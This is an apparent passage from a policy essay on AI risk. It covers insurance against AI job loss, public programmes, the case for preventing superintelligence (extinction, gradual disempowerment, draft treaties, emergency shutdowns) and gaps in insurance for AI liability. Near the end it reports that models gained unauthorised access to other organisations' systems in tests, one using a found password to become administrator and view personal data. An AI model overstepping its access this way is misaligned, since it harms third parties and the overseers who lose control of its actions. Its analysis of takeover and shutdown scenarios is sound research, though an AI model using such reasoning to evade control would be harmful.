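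Losing a job to AI is a different kind of harm from a cyberattack, but private insurance against it fails for familiar reasons. Suppose 100,000 workers each pay $1,000 a year for a policy that pays $40,000 if they lose their jobs. The insurer collects $100 million a year. In a normal year, 2% of the workers lose their jobs and the insurer pays out $80 million. If AI displaces 10% in one year, claims reach $400 million and the 10,000 displaced workers can no longer afford their premiums.

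Charging more would cause adverse selection, because workers in secure jobs would drop out. Savings are a poor alternative for many households. In the Federal Reserve's 2025 household survey, cited by the research group Equitable Growth, 37% of respondents said they could not cover a $400 purchase with cash or its equivalent.

Governments can require everyone to join an insurance scheme, and they can borrow in a bad year and recover the money later. Public schemes are still vulnerable to mass job losses, as private insurers are. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* (2025) warns that these losses would raise claims while reducing the number of workers who contribute. It proposes compulsory insurance that includes freelancers, with higher contributions from companies that use AI heavily. It acknowledges that the higher contributions could slow useful adoption of AI,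 particularly in small businesses.

Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* explains that US unemployment insurance was designed to replace income temporarily and support spending in recessions, not to help workers through a lasting change in the economy. *A Vetted Solution to Potential AI Job Loss*, from the workers' rights group NELP, says that in many states the system cannot do even the job it was designed for.

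*Resilient by Design* (Marinescu, 2025) proposes two programmes because nobody knows how long unemployment caused by AI would last. *AI Adjustment Insurance* would offer longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance to workers who lose a job but can find another. If someone moved from a job paying $60,000 to one paying $45,000, wage insurance that covered half the gap would pay $7,500 a year for a limited time. This would make it easier to accept the new job instead of waiting for one that pays as well as the old.

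The *Digital Dividend* is designed for an economy in which many jobs never return. Everyone would receive a small cash payment, financed by a tax on the digital sector, and the government could raise the payment if work became scarce. Revenue from the tax should grow as AI spreads, whereas contributions from wages would shrink. But even $100 a month for each of about 260 million American adults would cost more than $300 billion a year.

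Generous benefits may lead some people to look less hard for work. Marinescu thinks this effect is generally limited and matters less when jobs are scarce. If 100 people apply for ten jobs, employers can still fill all ten when some of the applicants stop looking. Administering the insurance is a harder problem, because someone must decide whether AI caused a layoff. A company with falling sales might blame AI for its layoffs, while one that automated gradually might never mention it.

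Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US programme for workers who lost jobs to imports, is a partial precedent. Its wage insurance helped people return to work sooner and recovered its cost through the taxes they paid. But Congress capped the programme's budget, so it reached few of the workers affected by trade. The good results may also depend on that small scale, because thousands of workers moving at once would compete for the same openings. The California Policy Lab's *AI and the Future of Work* concludes that very little is known about how well social insurance can handle displacement by AI. US proposals multiplied in 2026, but Brookings (2026) said they did not add up to a plan.

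### When public provision works badly

A government that lacks capacity may be least able to help the people who need it. Staff in places that cannot patch their own systems also tend to have little time to apply for grants or follow federal guidance. This favours programmes that require little work from local staff. Repairing a widely used records system once and installing the update automatically is easier than teaching thousands of clinics to find flaws in their own systems.

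Companies can also capture a programme, bending it to their own interests. A government that buys AI defences will probably buy many from the firms whose models create the danger. Bengio and colleagues describe how agencies could persuade those firms to provide early or discounted access to models for defensive work. This could help defenders a great deal, but it would also give officials a reason to avoid offending their suppliers. Minimum standards carry a similar risk. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, the most connected firms need the strictest standards, and such firms are often well placed to resist them.

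Buying one tool for everyone can create a shared weakness. Suppose 100 AI monitors watch for the same attack. If their errors are independent, averaging their readings cuts the variance of the error by 99%. If they all run on one underlying model and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the formula in Nagaraj and Lee gives a reduction of only 69%, and adding more copies cannot raise it above 70%. A public buyer may therefore do better with several suppliers, even if a single contract is cheaper.

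Public money can also replace private effort instead of adding to it. If several hospitals already pay for disease surveillance, a grant may let them spend less, since each cares mainly about the total amount of surveillance. Public money can increase private effort where the outcome depends on the weakest member of a group. Once public help has brought a neglected clinic up to standard, its neighbours have more reason to improve their own security.

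Help after a loss is more likely to weaken private effort. In the supplier example, a government promise to pay half of every firm's losses would halve w. The supplier would then reduce its hardening, which was already far too low, from 0.125 to about 0.063. A grant restricted to hardening would avoid this effect, as would a minimum standard attached to any promise of compensation.

### Countries that cannot pay

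Many countries lack the money, technical staff or institutions for much of this. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that adaptation depends on organisations' ability to monitor and respond to AI risks. A country with few electrical engineers may take much longer to restore power after an attack. A government with few links to AI companies may not hear about a new danger until it has caused harm.

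Poorer countries can copy some defences cheaply. Once someone has fixed a flaw in free software, a clinic in Malawi can use the same fix as one in Manchester. Hospitals, sewers and trusted public agencies are much harder to copy. A country could also buy protection from foreign companies, but it might then depend on them for essential services. Rich countries' preparations are therefore a poor guide to how much harm a widely available model could do elsewhere.

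Leigh's argument about free-riding applies to governments as well as firms. Every country gains if one of them pays for safer laboratories or better surveillance, so each may hope that another will pay. Jackson gives a more hopeful reason for governments to act, which is that a resilient country keeps more of the benefits of AI. Suppose AI brings a leading country benefits of 100 a year and costs of 90. A rival adopts the same technology five years later but keeps its costs 5% lower, at 85.5. The rival then gains 14.5 a year, compared with the leader's 10, and its total gain overtakes the leader's about 11 years after it adopts the technology.

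The numbers are only an illustration, and they depend on the rival receiving the same benefits despite starting later. But they suggest that governments have a selfish reason to protect their own hospitals and power grids. That reason is weaker for disease surveillance in another country, even though an outbreak there may spread. Rich countries would have to pay for some of these defences abroad, partly for their own sake.

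### Who should provide what

Jackson assigns tasks to individuals, firms, infrastructure operators, local governments and national governments. Individuals can keep some money in an account that their AI agent cannot access. Firms can limit how quickly an agent places orders, and power grid operators can keep a way to run the grid manually. National governments can provide technical help and set liability rules. The economics of public goods suggests a rough division of this work.

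| Protection | Who should provide it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Backups, spare staff and limits on a firm's own AI agents | Firms | They know their systems and keep most of the benefit |
| Disease surveillance | Governments, acting together | Everyone benefits, and countries can free-ride |
| Insurance against mass job loss | Governments | Claims arrive together, and private insurers attract the workers most at risk |
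| Security of highly connected suppliers | Both: firms do the work and governments set the minimum | Much of the loss falls on other firms |
| Patching in small hospitals, schools and utilities | Both: governments help pay and local staff keep services running | The weakest system can expose the others |
| Screening of DNA orders | Both: companies screen and governments make it universal | Attackers can look for a seller that does not check |
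| Vaccines and security tools with few paying customers | Both: governments promise payment and firms or laboratories develop them | One success can protect everyone |

The division does not settle who should pay for losses too large for private insurers. It also depends on governments and firms being able to act together in an emergency. Firefighters can cut the power to a burning building, but it is less clear whether a local emergency manager may disconnect a data centre hosting an AI agent that is disrupting the electricity grid, or could tell which of its many customers is running the agent. Jackson therefore recommends that governments check their legal powers in advance and that data centres develop ways to isolate one customer. Otherwise the manager may have to choose between letting the disruption continue and shutting down every service in the building, including ones that a hospital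 needs.

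## The case that prevention must come first

Backups, insurance and public programmes all rely on someone surviving the harm, still having the authority to act, and repairing what broke. If an emergency manager disconnects the wrong data centre, for example, someone can reconnect it the next day. Supporters of prevention think the worst outcomes of advanced AI would leave nobody able to make repairs. They therefore want governments to put most of their effort into controlling which AI systems exist and who can use them. They have four main arguments, and a reader can accept one without the others.

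### When nobody can pay or rebuild

Compensation requires a survivor to receive it and an institution to pay it. Extinction leaves neither, so spending on recovery has no value against it in the extended version of Jones's model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes two other outcomes from which humanity could not recover. In an *irreversible collapse*, people survive but permanently lose the capacity to rebuild a viable civilisation. In *permanent disempowerment*, they lose meaningful influence over the future and any realistic means of regaining it, even if they still live comfortably.

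Human extinction would be hard to cause, because people live all over the planet in very different conditions and some could adapt even to a severe disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore argue that anyone who predicts extinction must explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. Evidence that AI could cause a financial collapse or a regional war does not meet that standard.

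The usual explanation involves *superintelligence*, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every cognitive task. Writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) suggest in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a superintelligence might kill everyone, either deliberately, to stop people from building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing another goal. Unlike a virus, it could notice survivors and work against their recovery.

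Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. These answers are opinions, since nobody has data on such an event.

The same team thinks humanity would probably survive AI-enabled terrorism, war and economic upheaval. The argument from irreversibility therefore applies mainly to loss of control, and is not a reason for the hospital network to neglect its backups.

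### Failures that allow no second try

Adaptation usually improves through failure, as when anaesthetists studied old malpractice claims and changed their methods. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, argues that some problems do not allow this. One example in his *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) is the Mars Observer, an $813 million space probe that went silent in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Leaking vapours had probably built up in the fuel lines and exploded when the engine restarted. Nobody could repair the probe, but engineers could apply the lesson to later ones. There would be no later attempt if a superintelligence escaped control and killed everyone.

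Critics reply that people will learn from weaker systems first. Readers discussing Yudkowsky's post quote the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Joe Carlsmith, who expect experiments and survivable failures to teach a great deal. Yudkowsky's defenders agree that people will learn something, but doubt it will be enough. A comment on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* adds that gradual progress does not solve the problem, because lessons from AI that cannot overpower people will at some point have to hold for AI that can.

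This is hard to settle by experiment. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) point out in *Superintelligence Strategy* that if AI takes over AI research and each generation of systems designs the next, nobody can repeatedly test the later stages at full scale without risking disaster. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects change to be too fast for slow trial and error anyway. Reports of small failures would still be valuable, since those are the only failures anyone can study.

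### Opponents who adapt

Unlike a flood, an attacker looks for gaps in the defences. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that attackers have a lasting advantage in two areas. In biology, a pathogen copies itself while researchers are still looking for a treatment, and many viruses still have no cure. In critical infrastructure, as in hospitals, software is patched slowly, and flaws can remain for years or even decades, for instance because the developer has gone out of business. An attack on a power grid could also burn out transformers that take years to replace.

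They cite as a precedent the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American attempt during the Cold War to build a shield against nuclear missiles. Despite heavy spending, a reliable shield proved infeasible. They conclude that society should spread technologies that favour defenders but restrict those that favour attackers and could cause a catastrophe.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, can withstand attack much better. Money and better management can therefore reduce the weakness caused by slow patching, as the American hospital programmes are trying to do. The argument for putting prevention first is stronger for pathogens, because a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute than a software update.

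### Losing influence without an emergency

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a loss of control in which no AI system rebels and no accident occurs. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. About 60% of US GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, so firms must consider what workers and customers want. Governments also depend on their citizens' taxes and work. If AI did most jobs better and more cheaply, these institutions could prosper without most people. Strikes, boycotts and perhaps even votes would then have less effect.

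Each change makes the next more likely. Companies that profit from automation can use the money to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more automation. Employers and workers stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace. Meanwhile, the economy may grow quickly. In the milder outcome, people remain well off but lose their say over what the economy produces. In the severe outcome, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford necessities.

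Most of the instruments described so far need an event to trigger them. A slow loss of human influence produces no insurance claim or emergency call, and the usual economic statistics might look excellent. Some remedies could even make this loss worse. Marinescu's tax-funded Digital Dividend, for example, would protect people's incomes, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to keep its citizens represented.

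Prevention is difficult for this danger too, because there may be no single dangerous model for a regulator to ban. Kulveit and colleagues do not think making every AI system follow its designers' intentions would be enough, and they know of no plausible plan for stopping the process. They suggest measuring how much influence people have lost and protecting what remains, which is closer to adaptation than to prevention.

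Their argument also depends on AI becoming a better alternative to people in almost every role. Sienicki and Sienicki add that handing decisions to AI does not permanently disempower people as long as they keep a realistic way to take those decisions back.

### From restricted access to a worldwide halt

Supporters of prevention disagree about how much to prevent. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and small hostile states. They would treat advanced AI chips much like enriched uranium, with licences for sellers, inspections of data centres, and chips that disable themselves in a forbidden country. Developers would protect their models' trained parameters from theft and build safeguards against misuse into the models.

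They propose deterrence between the great powers rather than a general halt. Under this approach, a country that tried to dominate the others through AI should expect them to sabotage its project. They argue that a voluntary moratorium would forbid capabilities that armed forces want, and that a treaty nobody could verify would be ineffective.

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson finds that much of the economic evidence fits the claim that AI is a "normal" technology, like electricity or the car. But he asks what would follow if AI began to improve itself, since cars "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". According to Kapoor and Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Thompson concludes that AI is not normal, partly because its new abilities can surprise even its developers. He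 thinks this could justify "extraordinary" rules to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous, but he does not specify the rules.

Kapoor and Narayanan, who argue against such rules, consider an intervention more extraordinary if it acts before harm has been shown, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The US government took a step of this kind in June 2026. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that it banned worldwide access to Anthropic's Mythos model and barred the public release of OpenAI's latest model because of cyber risks. Officials lifted both restrictions by the end of the month. This shows that a government can act fast against a model that one company controls, but not that it could recall an open-weight model.

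Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go much further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction, so no one should build it. The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn* quotes Yudkowsky calling anything less than an effective treaty shutting AI down "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death".

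*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, available on the book's website, is less absolute than that remark. It would ban developing superintelligence and limit the number of computing operations used to train a model.

| Operations used in training | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Developers report the training in advance, and an international agency may monitor, pause or refuse it |
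| More than 10²⁴ | Banned, unless the agency grants an exception, for example for medical technology |

Countries would also have 120 days to move large groups of AI chips into facilities that the agency can inspect. An undeclared group could have at most the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Scher and colleagues use the same main thresholds in a plan led by the United States and China. People could go on using existing AI, but nobody could train another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, whose training used about four times the compute limit. The plan would also track chips, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose, which partly answers the complaint that treaties are hard to enforce. It does not solve the problem that armed forces want these capabilities. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for an agreement does not yet exist,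 and that a halt would sacrifice useful AI, impose costs on industry, give up the American lead and create some risk of authoritarian control.

Kapoor and Narayanan consider any such regime brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. Enriched uranium is hard to obtain, yet nuclear controls have still needed decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. With AI, one discovery that greatly reduced the computing needed for training could make a limit on computing ineffective. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. This ban would make the halt harder to evade, but it would also give governments control over what scientists may study and publish, which Kapoor and Narayanan fear.

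### Making an emergency shutdown survivable

The arguments from irreversibility treat adaptation as something that happens after a disaster. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, replies that preparation can also change whether the disaster becomes irreversible. The paper uses a distinction from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* between cases where regaining control is extremely costly and cases where it is impossible. Preparation should make the first kind less costly and move as many cases as possible out of the second. For example, every large power plant could have a physical off switch that people control and nobody can override through a computer network.

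Depending on the severity of an incident, operators might isolate a single data centre, or a government might restrict networks and computing across a region. As a last resort, governments could shut down power and industry on a large scale. Gruetzemacher expects that this would disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Leaders might therefore refuse to order a shutdown even when it was needed.

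Reserves of food and medicine, and spare power supplies, would change that decision. Suppose a worldwide shutdown would kill 400 million people, while an AI system that kept control would kill all 8 billion. If the shutdown was certain to work, a leader who wanted to minimise expected deaths would order it once the chance of extinction passed 5%. If reserves cut the deaths from a shutdown to 40 million, the leader would act at 0.5%. Early warnings are likely to be uncertain, so the lower threshold might allow action while it could still succeed.

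In this example, food reserves make extinction less likely, although they cannot reduce the damage it would do. The claim that adaptation is worthless against extinction is therefore too strong. Gruetzemacher also suggests that credible shutdown plans might deter an AI system from trying to take control, because success would be less certain.

The benefit depends on detecting and confirming the incident in time, and on countries acting together if the system runs in many of them. Gruetzemacher largely leaves these problems for later work. A lower threshold would also lead to more false alarms, each of which might kill millions. These preparations may be politically easier than slowing AI development, as Gruetzemacher claims, but by the paper's account no state has acted on existing research into feeding people after a global catastrophe. Emergency shutdowns also do little about a slow loss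 of influence, in which people may never agree that the emergency has begun.

### Would a superintelligence spare people it could exploit?

The economist Henry Thompson questions whether superintelligence would lead to human extinction. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026; first released November 2025) assumes an AI that cares nothing for people, wants their resources and is too strong for any government to punish. He argues that it might still restrain itself, as some bandits and dictators have, because people who lose everything leave or stop producing.

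In his central case, several equally strong AI systems each control a territory. The local system can take everything that people produce, or take a share small enough that they stay. If it takes everything, they move part of their productive capacity to a rival that takes less. The local system will settle for a share if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Here S is the system's gain from taking everything once, s is its income in each later period after people have left, and T is its income per period from taking a share. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures the system's patience. If δ is 0.9, the system values 100 next period as much as 90 now.

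If S is 100, T is 30 and s is 10, the system takes only a share when δ is at least 0.78. The table gives the total present value of each choice. Its last row changes one of Thompson's assumptions by letting the AI use what it seized to earn 40 a period without people.

| Choice | Patient AI (δ = 0.9) | Impatient AI (δ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Take a share every period | 300 | 60 |
| Take everything, then earn 10 a period | 190 | 110 |
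| Take everything, then earn 40 a period | 460 | 140 |

In Thompson's version, patience protects people because the AI loses income when they are gone. In the last row, the AI always does better by taking everything, and the more patient it is, the more it gains by doing so. Patience therefore protects people only if they produce more for the AI than it could produce with the same land, energy and materials.

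Thompson defends this assumption with the theory of comparative advantage. Even if the AI is better at everything, it gains by leaving simple work to people and using its own computing power for harder problems. But comparative advantage does not guarantee that people's work is worth what it costs to keep them alive. If a field could earn the AI more as a solar farm than by growing food for workers, the AI would have no economic reason to feed them. Kulveit and colleagues likewise warn that AI might outcompete people for scarce resources.

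The argument depends on other doubtful assumptions. People must be able to move, rival systems must not collude, and the first theft must leave its victims alive and free to go. The AI must also be patient. Thompson considers this likely because a digital system has no natural lifespan, but Gruetzemacher points out that a system expecting its developers to replace it soon may take large risks.

Thompson has answers for some of these failures. If people cannot leave, a patient AI would tax them rather than ruin them, as a self-interested autocrat would, because ruined people produce little. If the AI has only one chance to rob them, people could produce only what they need to live on until it pays in advance. That answer seems to hold only if the AI cannot force people to work, and Thompson discusses enslavement as a real possibility. If the AI needs nothing from people but harms them as a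 side effect, they could try to bribe it to stop, though it may want nothing they can offer.

Even if Thompson is right, people in several of these cases survive under a ruler they cannot remove or resist. Sienicki and Sienicki would call this permanent disempowerment if people had no realistic way to regain their influence. The model is therefore a reason not to assume that superintelligence must lead to extinction, but it is only a weak argument against trying to prevent it.

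### Catastrophes that leave room for recovery

Even an enormous catastrophe can allow recovery, as when Europe eventually recovered from the Black Death, which killed around half its population. By Sienicki and Sienicki's definitions, recovery requires survivors, enough remaining capacity to rebuild, and people who still have a say in their future or can regain it. It does not require the return of today's institutions or technology.

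| Catastrophe | How people could recover | What could prevent recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack that disables power grids | Run essential services by hand and replace damaged equipment | Food and medicine run out before the equipment arrives |
| Engineered pandemic | Isolate the sick, develop treatments and rebuild from unaffected areas | The disease reaches everyone, or too few people survive to rebuild |
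| AI system outside human control that still depends on equipment people can switch off | Shut the equipment down, remove the system and restore services | Nobody detects the problem or authorises the shutdown in time |
| Gradual loss of influence to AI | Take decisions back while people have the skills and legal power to do so | Essential services can no longer run without AI |
| Dictatorship supported by AI surveillance | Opponents or other states bring it down | Surveillance makes organised opposition impossible |
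| Superintelligence with secure control | None, unless it chooses to give up control | Its control is already secure |

A disaster's death toll is a poor guide to whether recovery is possible. A pandemic might kill hundreds of millions and still leave governments able to rebuild, while a dictatorship might kill far fewer and last indefinitely. Adaptation helps most in the first four cases, although in the fourth it has to begin before anyone recognises a disaster.

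These catastrophes can also follow one another. Gruetzemacher notes that damage to institutions in one incident could make it harder to respond to the next. A country that had just restored its power grid might have no reserves left for an emergency shutdown.

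## Can insurers cover losses caused by AI?

Insurers keep reserves to pay for rebuilding after a disaster. They can do this cheaply for house fires, but it is less clear that they can for losses caused by AI.

Insurers look for five things in a risk. They must be able to estimate its probability. Many customers should face it, more or less independently of one another. The worst possible loss should be limited. An investigator should be able to establish that a loss happened and that the policy covers it. Finally, customers should not become much more careless once they have a policy. Few risks fully meet all five conditions, and insurers charge more or cover less when a risk falls short.

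### How AI compares with a house fire

Fire insurers can estimate next year's claims from decades of past claims, but AI has almost no claims record. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, as saying in October 2026 that there had been "very limited claim activity to date". EconoFact describes the same problem in cyber insurance, where insurers lacked reliable historical data and the attacks kept changing. Testing AI systems can make up for some of the missing history, but only for failures common enough to appear in tests.

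For rare disasters, AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* suggests copying an exercise from the US terrorism insurance programme. The programme describes an imaginary event, such as a cyberattack that disables several cloud-computing platforms, and asks insurers to estimate the total losses. An insurer could use the estimate to decide how much cover it can afford to sell, but would still be guessing at the price because the exercise doesn't estimate the event's probability.

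A bigger problem is that losses caused by AI may not be independent of each other. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated AI camera system that inspects products on a factory line. A tired human inspector might miss one faulty unit, but the camera system could pass a whole production run of them and cause thousands of identical claims. If many factories use the same system, the claims also spread across many policies.

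A policy can cap what the insurer pays, however large the harm. Large insurers could also easily absorb a single loss like the one in 2024, when fraudsters used a deepfake video call to trick an employee in Hong Kong into transferring about $25 million. But a cap on each policy does little to limit an insurer's total loss if every policy pays out in the same week. Some contracts also have no cap. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, promises to cover another party's losses whatever their size.

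An investigator can usually confirm that a customer was injured or that files have disappeared. Showing that AI was the cause may be much harder, since people often edit or approve its work. This difficulty matters a great deal if cover depends on whether AI played a part, but little if the policy covers the loss regardless of cause.

Insurers have standard ways to limit moral hazard, such as making the customer pay the first part of each loss. These probably work well enough for a clinic that uses AI to draft letters, but they work less well for a developer whose worst accident would cost far more than it could pay.

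### The price of failing together

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of an AI failure that costs $10 million. It expects to pay $100 million a year, so the fair premium is $100,000 per firm. It also needs a reserve for bad years. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation of its total claims, which measures how much they vary from year to year, is

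$10 million × √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ $31 million

A reserve of three standard deviations, or about $94 million, is enough for almost any year. If investors want 8% a year for putting up this money, the reserve costs each firm about $7,500 a year.

Now suppose that all 1,000 firms rely on one AI model, which fails for all of them at once. Expected claims are still $100 million a year, but the insurer now has a 1% chance each year of having to pay $10 billion. It needs about $10 billion available, which adds roughly $800,000 to each firm's premium and brings it to about nine times the fair price. A reserve of three standard deviations would be only about $3 billion, so an insurer that held that amount would go bankrupt the first time the model failed.

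Finding more customers reduces the cost of the reserve only if their failures are independent.

| Firms insured | Added cost per firm if failures are independent | Added cost per firm if all fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $24,000 | About $800,000 |
| 1,000 | $7,500 | About $800,000 |
| 10,000 | $2,400 | About $800,000 |

Real firms face both kinds of failure. Suppose separate errors account for 0.9 percentage points of the 1% risk, and a failure of the shared model accounts for the other 0.1. An insurer that covers both still needs $10 billion and must charge about $900,000 per firm. If it excludes the shared failure, it can charge about $97,000. Covering the shared failure therefore accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the price, although it is only a tenth of the expected loss.

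This example exaggerates the cost for a large insurer, which can hold one reserve against both AI failures and earthquakes because the two will rarely happen in the same year. It can also pass some of the risk to other insurers. But insurers may hold too little capital. European Union rules require them to hold enough to survive all but the worst year in 200, and a failure with a one-in-1,000 chance is rare enough to fall outside that test. The test is a form of Value-at-Risk, so it has the defect shown in Chong's model.

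### Exclusions and silence

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI, and they generally covered losses involving it because nothing excluded them. Lawyers call this "silent AI". In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. They apply to commercial general liability insurance, which pays when a business harms someone else. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three forms of these exclusions.

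| ISO form | Harm from generative AI that it excludes |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes libel |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under the cover for products and completed work |

Phillips (2026) reports in *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot*, an industry opinion piece, that more than 60 US insurance groups have asked regulators for permission to use AI exclusions. Not all of them have added these to their policies. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler in July that nobody would know how widely insurers were using the exclusions until customers came to renew. The number of requests is therefore better evidence of insurers' worry than of how many businesses have lost cover.

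The correlation example shows why an insurer would want to exclude a failure that hits all its customers. But CG 40 47 also excludes a single injury caused by a single mistake, which an insurer could pool like any other accident. Insurers may prefer the broad exclusion because they have no data for separating the two kinds of loss. An exclusion can hurt customers more than a higher premium would because, as CSIS points out, businesses routinely refuse to deal with suppliers who cannot prove that they are insured.

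When a policy doesn't mention AI, neither the insurer nor the customer knows what it covers until someone makes a claim. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurance start-up Testudo, told Ross (2026) that traditional insurers are "silently covering a risk that they don't really understand". He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the point seems fair. An insurer that doesn't know how many of its customers use the same model cannot work out how large a reserve it needs.

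### What counts as "arising out of" AI?

CG 40 47 excludes harm "arising out of" generative AI. Suppose a toolmaker has a chatbot draft a safety manual, an engineer approves it without noticing that a warning is missing, and a customer is injured. The insurer could argue that the injury arose out of generative AI. The toolmaker could reply that the cause was the engineer's carelessness, which its policy covers. Phillips warns that broad wording lets an insurer contest a claim simply because someone used an AI tool, even if human error was the main cause.

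US courts often read "arising out of" as requiring only a loose causal connection, which favours the insurer. But they also tend to read exclusions narrowly and to resolve unclear wording in the policyholder's favour. Courts in different states may well reach different answers on the same facts.

The definition of generative AI is also open to argument. It covers a system that is trained on data and can create "content or responses", including text, images and code. A chatbot plainly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a factory camera that only marks each part as good or faulty does. Lyons's example of thousands of identical claims involves this kind of camera system.

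Nick Studer, who heads Marsh's risk business, argues that AI is often just a new form of an old danger and that nobody will be able to "unbundle" it from the other causes of a loss. He opposes excluding such losses from insurance. Marsh arranges cover for businesses, so one would expect it to take their side, but Studer's argument gets stronger as AI spreads. If toolmakers use a chatbot at some stage in producing nearly every manual, an exclusion for generative AI could remove most of the cover they thought they had bought.

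A cyber policy might cover losses caused by an intruder who steals a password, but an AI agent that wrecks a company's files may have had permission to use them. Saini reports doubts about whether policies cover the resulting disruption. An agent may also damage the systems of a company that never used it. Anthropic disclosed in its share-offering documents that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that one model used a password it had found to become an administrator, changed system settings and looked at someone's personal information. To the victim, this resembles an ordinary break-in, so the victim's cyber insurer might pay and then try to recover the money from Anthropic.

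### Cover for users and for developers

Specialist insurers have started to fill some of the gaps. Testudo sells cover for harm caused by a company's generative AI, and launched it with support from the insurance market Lloyd's of London. Testudo can quote a price within an hour, based on the customer's business, the AI model and what the customer uses it for. It also scans US lawsuits to see where claims are coming from. Other start-ups named by the Institute for Law & AI include Armilla AI, Vouch and AIUC.

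Such products can leave many losses uncovered. A policy that Armilla introduced through Lloyd's in 2025 pays when an AI system performs clearly worse than it did at the start, for instance if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. The insurer can measure such a fall, which makes its task easier. But a customer whose chatbot stays at 95% gets nothing for the errors it still makes, however expensive one of them is.

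The companies that build the leading models have much greater difficulty getting cover. Semafor reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* quotes a person who put the figure much lower, but everyone consulted agreed that the cover fell far short of the possible claims. Even $300 million is consistent with Trout's expectation that ordinary insurers would refuse to cover much more than $500 million. Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber risk at the broker Aon, said that insurers could not afford a mistake by an AI provider that became "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

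A year later, the AI developer Anthropic gave investors a similar warning. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before its planned share offering, includes a section on the company's insurance. Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, quotes the filing as saying that current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage". The filing also says that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

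More capital would increase insurers' capacity to cover losses caused by AI, but an insurer with plenty of money might still refuse a risk it lacks the expertise to estimate.

Companies list everything that might go wrong partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by investors, and Mills counts over 90 pages of risks in this filing, so the warning is not a forecast. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated books is firmer evidence, because the company's insurance did not pay the full amount. That loss came from how Anthropic obtained its training data rather than from a model's behaviour, so it offers little evidence about AI accidents. It does suggest that a developer can exhaust its insurance long before a catastrophe.

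### The record of cyber insurance

Insurers faced a similar problem about 20 years ago, when they realised that ordinary property and liability policies might cover hacking, even though premiums didn't account for it. Lyons recounts that they responded with exclusions and then sold separate cyber policies. By the mid-2020s, customers worldwide were paying about $15 billion a year for these policies. AI exclusions could likewise lead to a specialist market rather than a permanent end to cover.

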